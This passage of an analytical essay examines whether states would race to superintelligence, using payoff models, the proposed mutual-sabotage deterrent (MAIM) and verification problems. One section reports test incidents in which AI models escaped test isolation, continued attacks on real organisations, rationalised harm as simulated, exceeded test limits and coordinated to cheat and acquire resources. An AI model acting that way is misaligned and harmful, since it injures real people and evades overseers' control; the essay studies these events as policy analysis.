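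The history of arms cuts supports the reply more strongly. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. States eliminated about five-sixths of the total and kept the rest as a deterrent, which they could not have done with Kahn's machine. Mikhail Gorbachev, who negotiated the first deep reductions for the Soviet Union, later said that research on nuclear winter had helped persuade him.

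Cutting yield reduces the danger less than it might seem to, because the amount of soot depends on what burns. The 4,400 weapons in the worst famine estimate have a combined yield of 440 megatons, about 2% of the American total in 1960. To rule out a war on that scale, the United States and Russia would have to cut the number of weapons they could fire at cities, not just the yield of each one. They have had decades of peace to do this, but once a war began, their leaders might have only minutes to decide whether to stop.

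## Whether states would see advanced AI as a doomsday device

Some researchers think superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, would kill everyone, including its builders and their rivals. The companies and governments that want it do not intend this. A government that was sure it would happen would have the same reason to refuse superintelligence as to refuse a doomsday device. The choice would be harder if the government put the chance at one in ten, because AI also offers benefits that no doomsday device could.

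### Why winning the race might be fatal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, state the claim in the title of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) is a shorter statement of the institute's case. It argues that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human ability, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that those goals would very probably be the wrong ones, and that the mistake would be lethal. If researchers build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it says, "the expected outcome is human extinction". On this view, it makes no difference which country builds one first.

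In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain how an AI could end up with the wrong goals. Its developers might specify a goal badly. Even if they specify it well, training might produce a slightly different one. A harmless-looking goal could also be dangerous, because power is useful for achieving almost any goal. The result could be a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

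Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, whose advocates assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. An AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the state that built it, so losing control of it would threaten that state. The advantage would be decisive only if the AI improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and that pace would leave engineers little time to learn to control it. A race would also draw money and people away from research on control.

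They see two more risks for the state leading the race. Rivals might attack its data centres before it finished, and some strategists want to make this threat a policy of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If the project succeeded, the few people who controlled the AI could overpower their own country's government.

This argument gives stronger reasons to think that losing control of advanced AI would be disastrous than to think that it is likely. A nuclear arsenal could also destroy the country that owns it, but its owner can usually keep it under control. Fast progress would make AI harder to control, but Katzke and Futerman leave open the technical question of how much harder.

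### Doubts about the danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. They think people can keep control of AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do.

In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) gives a different reason for calm. He thinks people are protected from a sudden takeover for now because AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are capable but unreliable. He doesn't expect this gap between ability and reliability to last, but he worries more about what companies will do to human work to close it.

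People can also trust today's AI but fear its successors. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", meaning they mostly behave as people want, but that he remained very worried about future ones.

Surveys find no consensus. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), between 38% and 51% of respondents in a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction or permanent loss of control at 10% or more. The rest, about half or more, put it below 10%. A head of state who asked experts for advice could easily hear either answer.

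### How AI differs from a doomsday device

The officials who rejected Kahn's machine knew what it would do. An AI developer that destroyed humanity would do so by mistake, after deciding that its system was safe enough. Officials as horrified by extinction as Kahn's audience could therefore still approve the project if they believed the experts who expected it to go well.

The benefits differ too, because a doomsday device is useful only as a threat and gives its owner nothing in a year when nobody planned to attack. AI is useful for business, science and war long before it reaches superintelligence, so a government can want each improvement for its own sake, as it wanted each addition to its nuclear arsenal. Kahn thought satisfied powers would not risk everything for a better deterrent, but such a power can keep funding AI without seeing this as a gamble.

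These steady benefits should weaken one motive for racing. Katzke and Futerman point out that if AI improves gradually and spreads from country to country, rivals can keep up, and the first to reach superintelligence gains no decisive advantage. Gradual progress also makes it harder to say where to stop.

Officials could at least argue about a bomb's yield, such as the 10,000 megatons that shocked Teller's advisers, and the test ban set a limit that other countries could monitor. AI has no agreed equivalent. Anthropic sets its own thresholds, including one for AI that automates AI research, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked the company's conclusions using data that the public can't see. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers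 it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR published this review in November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. Anthropic had also updated that threshold since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

Outsiders can't easily check the judgment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence might help other AI developers. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of what they saw, and a rival government would know far less than they did.

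Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a visible line, because they think a superintelligence project would need data centres so large that other countries would notice. They are probably right, at least until somebody finds a method that needs less computing power or a way to spread the work over many sites. But a large data centre can also serve ordinary customers, and a satellite photograph doesn't show how capable the AI inside has become.

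Finally, states build nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. A government would have had to request, fund and approve Kahn's machine, and could have stopped it at any of those steps. AI companies can proceed with investors' money. To show the same restraint, a government would have to stop work that is already under way and that many of its citizens profit from.

### A race with invented numbers

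To illustrate how these differences could affect a government's choice, suppose two rival states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. For each state, winning is worth 10, losing to the rival −10, the status quo 0 and catastrophe −90.

If the rival holds back, a state that races will win unless there is a catastrophe. Where *p* is the chance of catastrophe, its expected result is

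10 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = 10 − 100p

Holding back scores 0, so racing pays only when *p* is below 10%.

If the rival races, racing is a terrible option for a state but still better than holding back. When both race, they have even odds of winning, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. The gain from winning and the loss from losing cancel out, so racing scores 20% of −90, or −18. Holding back scores −26, because the state has an 80% chance of losing to the rival and a 20% chance of dying in the rival's catastrophe.

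Racing could also make both sides careless. If haste raises the chance of catastrophe to 30% when both race, racing scores −27. Holding back is then slightly better, since it still scores −26 because a rival that races alone has no need to hurry.

| Chance of catastrophe | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race 5, hold back 0 | Race −4.5, hold back −14 | Race either way |
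| 20% | Race −10, hold back 0 | Race −18, hold back −26 | Do what the rival does |
| 20%, or 30% if both race | Race −10, hold back 0 | Race −27, hold back −26 | Hold back either way |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score −4.5, although both could have scored 0 by holding back. The second row is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. If they are right, governments can avoid the race without changing what they want, provided each becomes confident enough that the other will hold back.

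How confident a state must be that its rival will hold back depends on the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is 20%, the state should hold back if it thinks the rival is less than about 56% likely to race. This supports Katzke and Futerman's view that countries could manage with imperfect inspections. But if the chance of catastrophe is 12%, the limit falls to about 19%, and below 10% no amount of trust is enough to justify holding back. The surveyed researchers disagree about whether the true figure is above or below 10%.

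Leaders' fear of defeat matters just as much. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will build superintelligence. In the illustration, if the score for losing changes from −10 to −90, the state still faces a trust dilemma at a 20% risk, but it should hold back only if the rival is less than 20% likely to race.

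### The suicide region

The economic model in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. Tan argues that once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe has no effect on whether states go ahead.

In the illustration, when the rival races and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins, racing and holding back both carry a 20% chance of −90. Their scores differ by 8 points because holding back also carries an 80% chance that everyone survives but the rival wins. If catastrophe is a hundred times worse, at −9,000, racing scores −1,800 and holding back −1,808, which is still a difference of 8.

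Tan turns this into two thresholds for the value of the AI to the state that deploys it first, assuming the loser gets nothing:

- **To beat the rival**, the value must exceed I/π, where I is the cost of building the AI and π is the chance that it is safe.
- **To be worth deploying at all**, the value must exceed (I + (1 − π) × D)/π, where D is the damage from a catastrophe.

If the AI costs 1, has an 80% chance of being safe and would do 90 of damage if it failed, the thresholds are 1.25 and 23.75. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a state deploys AI even though it expects the result to be worse than if nobody did. Greater potential damage widens this region. Raising the damage to 900 moves the upper threshold to about 226 and leaves the lower one at 1.25.

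In his model, a state that decides against a nuclear first strike survives, so more destructive weapons make striking less attractive. A state that decides against deploying AI has no such protection if its rival deploys it anyway.

The size of the damage is irrelevant only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. It matters again if racing makes a catastrophe even slightly more likely than letting the rival win would. With the haste assumed in the third row of the table and a catastrophe valued at −9,000, racing scores −2,700 and holding back scores −1,808, so holding back is better. Tan's result also depends on the winner taking nearly all the benefits. If the loser were sure of half of them, Tan's lower threshold would become infinite, and no state would have a reason to go first.

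Katzke and Futerman mostly describe states that can still decide not to start racing, while Tan describes states that assume it is too late, so both can be right about different moments. A government that wanted to avoid Tan's trap would therefore need to build trust before each side assumed the other was racing.

The trap is worse when a state believes it is more competent than its rival. Suppose it thinks its own AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance. If a catastrophe would do 90 points of damage, going first gains the state an extra 9 points by keeping the more dangerous AI from being first. The more it fears catastrophe, the stronger this reason to race. Tan finds the same reasoning in AI companies, citing Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who have all justified their work partly by the danger of leaving the field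 to others. Nobody could have made that argument for a doomsday machine, because it would kill everyone no matter who owned it.

Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion because, in their model, a state that pauses can still win later with a safe AI. If a state races and wins, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. When two rivals are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little technical uncertainty, their formulas make racing the only stable outcome if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above about 8.9 times, both states pause whatever the other does. Between those two thresholds, they face a trust dilemma.

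In the model, a leading state also has more reason for caution than a lagging one. If the leader would win an even-handed contest 88% of the time, there is a range, from about 1.4 to 3.6 times the value of winning, in which it should pause while its rival keeps racing. The laggard resembles the desperate state that worried Kahn, because it is less likely to win safely and so has less to lose by gambling. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The researchers' 15% is an assumption based on surveys with widely varying results.

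### What AI systems did in tests

In 2026 governments got more concrete evidence than surveys. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

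In these tests, a model has to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The three models reacted differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and continued the attack.
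- Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. It published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.
- An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed a fourth case, from January. The company judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Mythos 5's recklessness worried Anthropic most, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan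 Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. This behaviour is harder to explain by a false belief about internet access, because the institute had deliberately switched that access on.

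These cases show that a capable model can do real harm while trying to complete the task it was given, and that its developer may not notice for months, but they do not show models trying to take power. Anthropic saw no evidence in its first three cases that a model was pursuing a goal of its own, and found no attempt at concealment in any of the four. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The company had switched off the safeguards it uses for released models, so the tests are better evidence of what the models are inclined to do than of how often customers would see it.

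The OpenAI case is more worrying because its models broke out of isolation instead of finding an open connection. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, describes groups of AI agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. If that description is fair, the agents' behaviour was much closer to what the book warned about, though evading a company's controls for a while is still far from defeating every government on earth.

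Tan predicts that warnings short of extinction will not slow a race, because the prize for winning stays the same. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, and that a number of researchers and industry leaders now favour slowing AI development as a whole. This first response is only weak evidence against Tan's prediction, because a company can slow part of its training without giving up the race.

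### How far the reassurance goes

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (behaviour their developers did not intend). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July, mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the company's methods would reveal the risk if it were higher.

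The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but removed nothing, so its criticism is unlikely to reflect the company's influence. However, the reviewers could not check most of the underlying evidence themselves.

For a government deciding whether to race, the reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. The rating is low because the models' abilities are limited, which protects people only until developers overcome the limits, as they are trying to do. Skorburg's reassurance about unreliable agents has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. If they do, good behaviour in a test is poor evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

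A government can't determine from this evidence whether the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence is above or below 10%. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. The officials who studied giant bombs were also uncertain, but they could calculate a blast radius and test a smaller bomb first. A smaller AI may behave well only because it is small, so testing it may not reveal how a larger one would behave.

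Roussel and colleagues point out that governments will act on the risk they perceive, and argue that concern has been rising since 2023. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have set up. The incidents of 2026 sustained that concern. On 30 September METR's president addressed a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing called "Rogue AI" (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But the hearing was about attacks by AI agents, and a senator can worry about those without believing that AI could kill everyone. A government worried only about such attacks would demand safer tests and better security, but could still want its own companies to win the AI race.

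## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

A government that decides not to race to superintelligence still has to worry about a rival that races. In Tan's model, it can do little about such a rival, because the loser of an AI race has no equivalent of a nuclear second strike. But it might sabotage the rival's project before the race is over. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) on the threat of such sabotage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

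### What the proposal claims

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect them to disable its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have a reason to do this because the state may use the AI to subjugate them, or may lose control of the AI, which may then kill them. Rivals are also able to do this, because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call MAIM the default, which already holds without a treaty as long as states recognise it.

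In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, the policy researcher Oscar Delaney split this claim into three steps and gave each a probability. He saw a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he saw a 60% chance that China would launch attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but raising each by ten percentage points gives only 39%, which is still low for a default outcome.

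The first step depends on what superintelligence could do to nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They point out that submarines are hard to find and nuclear weapons are not networked. If these weapons still deter attack, a country that loses the AI race can defend its own territory, though it can no longer police the world. It then has much less reason to risk a war over a rival's AI, unless it also fears that the rival will lose control of it.

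Hendrycks and colleagues make a second claim, that states should work to keep the threat of sabotage both believable and limited. They describe a ladder of responses that starts with spying and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. At the top are hostilities that go beyond AI. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary, and they set several conditions for stability:

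- Each side knows the ladder and believes that the other will climb it.
- Data centres are far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
- Neither side fortifies its projects. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the superpowers limited their missile defences and so stayed vulnerable to each other.
- Inspections help states to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.
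- Advanced chips stay out of the hands of terrorists and reckless governments.

The arrangement is meant to be temporary. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) hope it will delay superintelligence for some years, until states can move to a system they can verify.

### Punishing construction instead of attack

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is threatened? | The attacker's cities and people | The AI project, and more as a last resort |
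| When must the threat be carried out? | After an attack | Before the rival succeeds |
| Can others see the trigger? | Yes, usually | Only in part |
| Can the target recover? | Hardly | Probably, after a delay |

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) punishes a rival for building advanced AI, whereas nuclear deterrence allows it to own weapons and punishes it only for using them. MAIM resembles the first rule Kahn expected each side to impose, which was that the other may not have a doomsday machine. Sabotage is a far milder penalty than setting off such a machine, though, so a mistake would be survivable if the conflict stopped there.

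A threat of sabotage is in one way easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage can still prevent what the saboteur fears, while retaliation comes after the attack and saves nobody. But sabotage has to come early. A Soviet leader who trusted Perimeter could wait for proof of an attack, whereas a leader who waits for proof under MAIM may act too late.

A more serious weakness is that a rival could recover from sabotage. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other covertly, and both keep building AI, but more slowly, though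 he admits that this is a small sample.

A simple sum shows how much this matters. Let W be what a state gains if its project succeeds, s the chance that sabotage stops it, and C the extra cost of being sabotaged compared with giving up voluntarily. The threat deters the state only if

s > W/(W + C)

If W is 10, sabotage must work more than 91% of the time when C is 1, and more than half the time when C is 10. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr objected that C would be close to zero, because a state loses its programme whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged. With C that low, no realistic success rate would be enough to deter a state.

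Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a rival that won't be deterred. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack. That is a reasonable case for using MAIM to slow a rival down, but it is much weaker than the claim that no state would dare to try. The other way to strengthen the threat is to raise C by punishing the rival in areas unrelated to AI, which Abecassis considers far more dangerous.

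### Where to draw the line

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that no step in AI development is as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack, and that a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small to justify attacking it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a usable line exists where a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation without human help. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which gives rivals time to act. Abecassis thinks the line comes too late to allow any margin for error. The line is also blurred, because AI takes over research gradually, and a model trained to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, even if its developers didn't intend that.

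They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a government knows when it is attacking a power grid, while an AI developer may not know when it has crossed a line. Even METR was unsure whether Anthropic had crossed its own early warning threshold.

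If talks fail to make the line clear, Hendrycks and Khoja expect early, mild attacks to do so. But an attack can't warn a rival that doesn't notice it or mistakes it for an accident, and *Superintelligence Strategy* favours some covert methods precisely because they leave few signs.

### What outsiders can see

Other countries can detect traces of AI development on their own, as they can with atmospheric nuclear tests, but most of these traces show a country's resources rather than what it has achieved.

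| Visible sign | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a country has | What the chips are doing |
| Data centres, their power use and heat | Where the largest sites are | Whether they are training a new model or serving customers |
| Published models | What a developer has already managed to do | Any stronger models it keeps to itself |

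Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may leave no outward sign. His example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 cost much less to develop than leading American models. Its developers partly credited better algorithms, and senior American officials said the model had surprised them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats the difficulty of seeing when a rival nears superintelligence as one of the most obvious limits of the nuclear analogy.

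Arnold fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and take it for a dash to superintelligence, or that they might miss a new kind of model altogether. False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival is on the verge of success in 2% of years, and that analysts raise the alarm in 90% of those years and, wrongly, in 10% of the others. Over a century, they would raise roughly two correct alarms and ten false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project.

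Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. In their view, the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is supposed to lead to inspections, but a state needs inspections to know when to carry it out. The argument is not completely circular, since spying would provide some information before inspections began, but the first threats would be based on the worst evidence.

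AI projects would be harder to see if developers spread their computing over many sites or hid it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues have a good answer for now, estimating that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. For the longer term, one defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that states might agree to keep their computing centralised so that it stayed vulnerable to sabotage.

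Without such an agreement, the milder options could disappear first. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone. Mazarr doubts that even this threat would be believable, because there are hundreds of AI-related targets and neither country could hit them all without nuclear weapons.

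### Proposals for verification

In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues suggested licences that record where each advanced chip goes, chips that can check their own location, and cameras that reveal tampering. They also imagined AI inspectors that would examine a project's code on site and report only whether it kept to the rules. This could in principle avoid the risk that a human inspector would learn or leak secrets.

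The inspectors did not exist, and Arnold objected in August 2025 that they might not be ready before AI passed the critical thresholds. A month later, Hendrycks and Khoja called research on inspection methods early but promising. Inspectors would also have to know what to measure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still described assessments of AI's abilities as imprecise and "frequently off target". They expect rival governments to disagree about who is ahead, so both might enter a war expecting to win.

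Abecassis would avoid much of this problem by drawing the line earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at large concentrations of computing power. Outsiders can see both, and there would be more time to respond. But everyone would have to wait for some of AI's benefits.

An article from the National Institute for Public Policy rejects counting and capping altogether, arguing that AI is a general-purpose technology and not a class of weapon. It adds that slowing everyone down would favour China, which is behind in important areas. The first objection is stronger against a limit on AI systems than against a limit on chips, which inspectors can at least count. But states could cheat on either kind of limit. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation, and most AI work already has a civilian purpose.

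Delaney thinks whether any standoff lasts will depend on verification, because a state that can't check on its rival has a reason to break out first. He recommends verification research to both supporters and critics of MAIM.

### War, haste and concealment

An attack meant to stop an AI project could start a larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, and then their threat of sabotage would not be believable. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side searching the other's projects for signs of danger.

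Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states would fight over superintelligence with or without MAIM, and that an agreed escalation ladder is safer than improvised attacks. They are probably right that the race is dangerous in itself. But that doesn't show that announcing the threat reduces the danger, and the historical record gives their argument limited support. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

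Mazarr argues that the threat could also make states hurry, because a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks can then prevent the attack. A state could instead hide its progress. Wildeford and Delaney sketch an American strategy of protecting AI projects, keeping rivals uncertain about how far along they are, and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

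Hendrycks and Khoja think concealment would be expensive and would reveal a state's intentions. Yet a state might protect its AI for ordinary reasons, such as keeping out thieves. Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to guard their models against terrorists but leave their projects exposed to rival governments. Delaney points out that a supporter of MAIM should therefore oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI developers.

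Companies and governments are unlikely to accept that. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) instead urges the United States to commit to specific penalties, such as economic sanctions, for anyone who steals or sabotages American AI.

### Mazarr's alternative

In early 2026 Mazarr proposed a strategy that he called Resilient Equilibrium. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive through a thousand small steps and in some fields long before others. No single moment would then give one country total control, and there would be nothing for a pre-emptive attack to prevent. His strategy has four parts:

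- **Restraint and reassurance.** The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects.
- **Intelligence.** Each government learns as much as it can about foreign AI, and watches for misuse and loss of control.
- **Keeping up.** The United States keeps investing so that it never falls far enough behind to panic.
- **Resilience.** The country disperses and protects its AI infrastructure, and prepares its hospitals, power grids and other services to withstand attacks and accidents. Mazarr considers this the most important part.

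He models resilience on assured retaliation. In his view, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and MAIM reverses this by making the first strike a permanent threat. Resilience and MAIM also conflict in practice, because resilience requires states to disperse and protect their data centres, which *Superintelligence Strategy* advises against.

Events so far fit Mazarr's account fairly well. He saw no sign that either government expected a sudden, decisive shift in power. He also predicted a series of smaller dangers, possibly within months, including AI models that cause harm on their own. The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed from July on were roughly that kind of harm. But they aren't enough to tell whether progress will stay gradual. If it doesn't, his strategy leaves a state with few ways to stop a rival.

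His first element depends on promises that may be worthless once one side is far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja had already argued that American assurances would not reassure Russia, for example, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine a promise that would still bind a country with overwhelming power. But a rival may not need to be certain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a little more confidence might keep it from starting a preventive war, much as the states in the earlier payoff example could hold back without being sure of each other.

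Resilience offers less protection against a rival losing control of its AI. A government can make its own systems safer and repair its own power grid, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, neither would protect it from a superintelligence built abroad. MAIM would at least give it a way to interfere with the rival's project.

Other researchers at RAND have reached similar conclusions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prepare to withstand a dangerous transition, whoever is ahead. In July 2026 RAND published an argument that resilient countries could lose the race to advanced AI and still pull ahead afterwards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the work comes from one institution and Mueller helped Mazarr write the original critique of MAIM. Rendall and colleagues,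 who are not part of that group, also advise the United States to avoid provoking a race, and they think China does not yet appear determined to start one.

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent could do more dangerous things than sabotage. Goldstein and Salib expect that some nuclear states might give more people the authority to launch, or adopt automatic systems like the Dead Hand. A weaker state might threaten to cause a nuclear winter rather than let a country with AGI destroy it. That would be very close to what Kahn feared, a desperate state with a doomsday device.

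## Cost, dissent and norms in AI development

Even without a threat of sabotage, a country's AI developers might hold back. They could run out of money, find that a safer kind of AI meets their needs, or lose the engineers they need. Their government could also agree on limits with other countries. All four pressures had some effect on Cold War weapons.

### A project that earns money

Kahn's hypothetical $10 billion for a Doomsday Machine is roughly $110 billion in today's money. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count showing that five American companies, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, have committed more than 25 times as much to future spending, mostly on AI. The total is loose because it mixes short-term orders with leases of up to 30 years and includes some purchases unrelated to data centres. But *Big tech spends more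 than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reports that the companies had already spent over $1 trillion by July, with another $745 billion to come in 2026 alone.

Weapons earned no revenue, so officials who wanted the money or laboratories for other bombs had reason to object to an expensive one. An AI company can fund its next model with sales of the last one, or borrow against the sales it expects, so it never faces the kind of budget review that Kahn thought would stop his doomsday machine.

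A company's accounts also leave out most of the harm it might do. Suppose a project costs 100, should earn 120, and has a 1% chance of doing 100,000 of damage to the world. The expected damage is 1,000, fifty times the profit. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so if it is worth 500, the risk lowers its expected profit by only 5, to 15. An executive who thought the damage might include his own death could still stop the project, but that reason wouldn't appear in the accounts.

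The revenue may still fall short. The spending has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Stanciuc also cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that much of the investment may never pay off. If lenders lost confidence, cost could slow AI after all. But the slowdown would come when money was short, which might not be when AI was dangerous. The data centres would also still exist, and somebody could buy them cheaply.

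Concentrated spending could make a deliberate limit easier to enforce, because a government could regulate much of the industry through a handful of firms. Alphabet and Meta together account for more than half of the $3 trillion, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

However, those firms would have a lot to lose, and the amount is growing. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year earlier. A company that owes decades of rent will resist any rule that might leave its buildings unused.

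If AI companies were barred from building more powerful models, their data centres could still run existing models for paying customers. The companies would lose only the income they expect from future models. They can afford a limit if that income is a small part of what investors are paying for, but if it is the largest part, they will fight the limit as a threat to their survival.

### Whether a weaker AI would do

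Armed forces gave up giant bombs fairly easily because several smaller ones destroyed more. Narrow AI systems, which do one job, might substitute for superintelligence in the same way. So might less autonomous systems, which answer questions or propose actions but leave the decisions to people.

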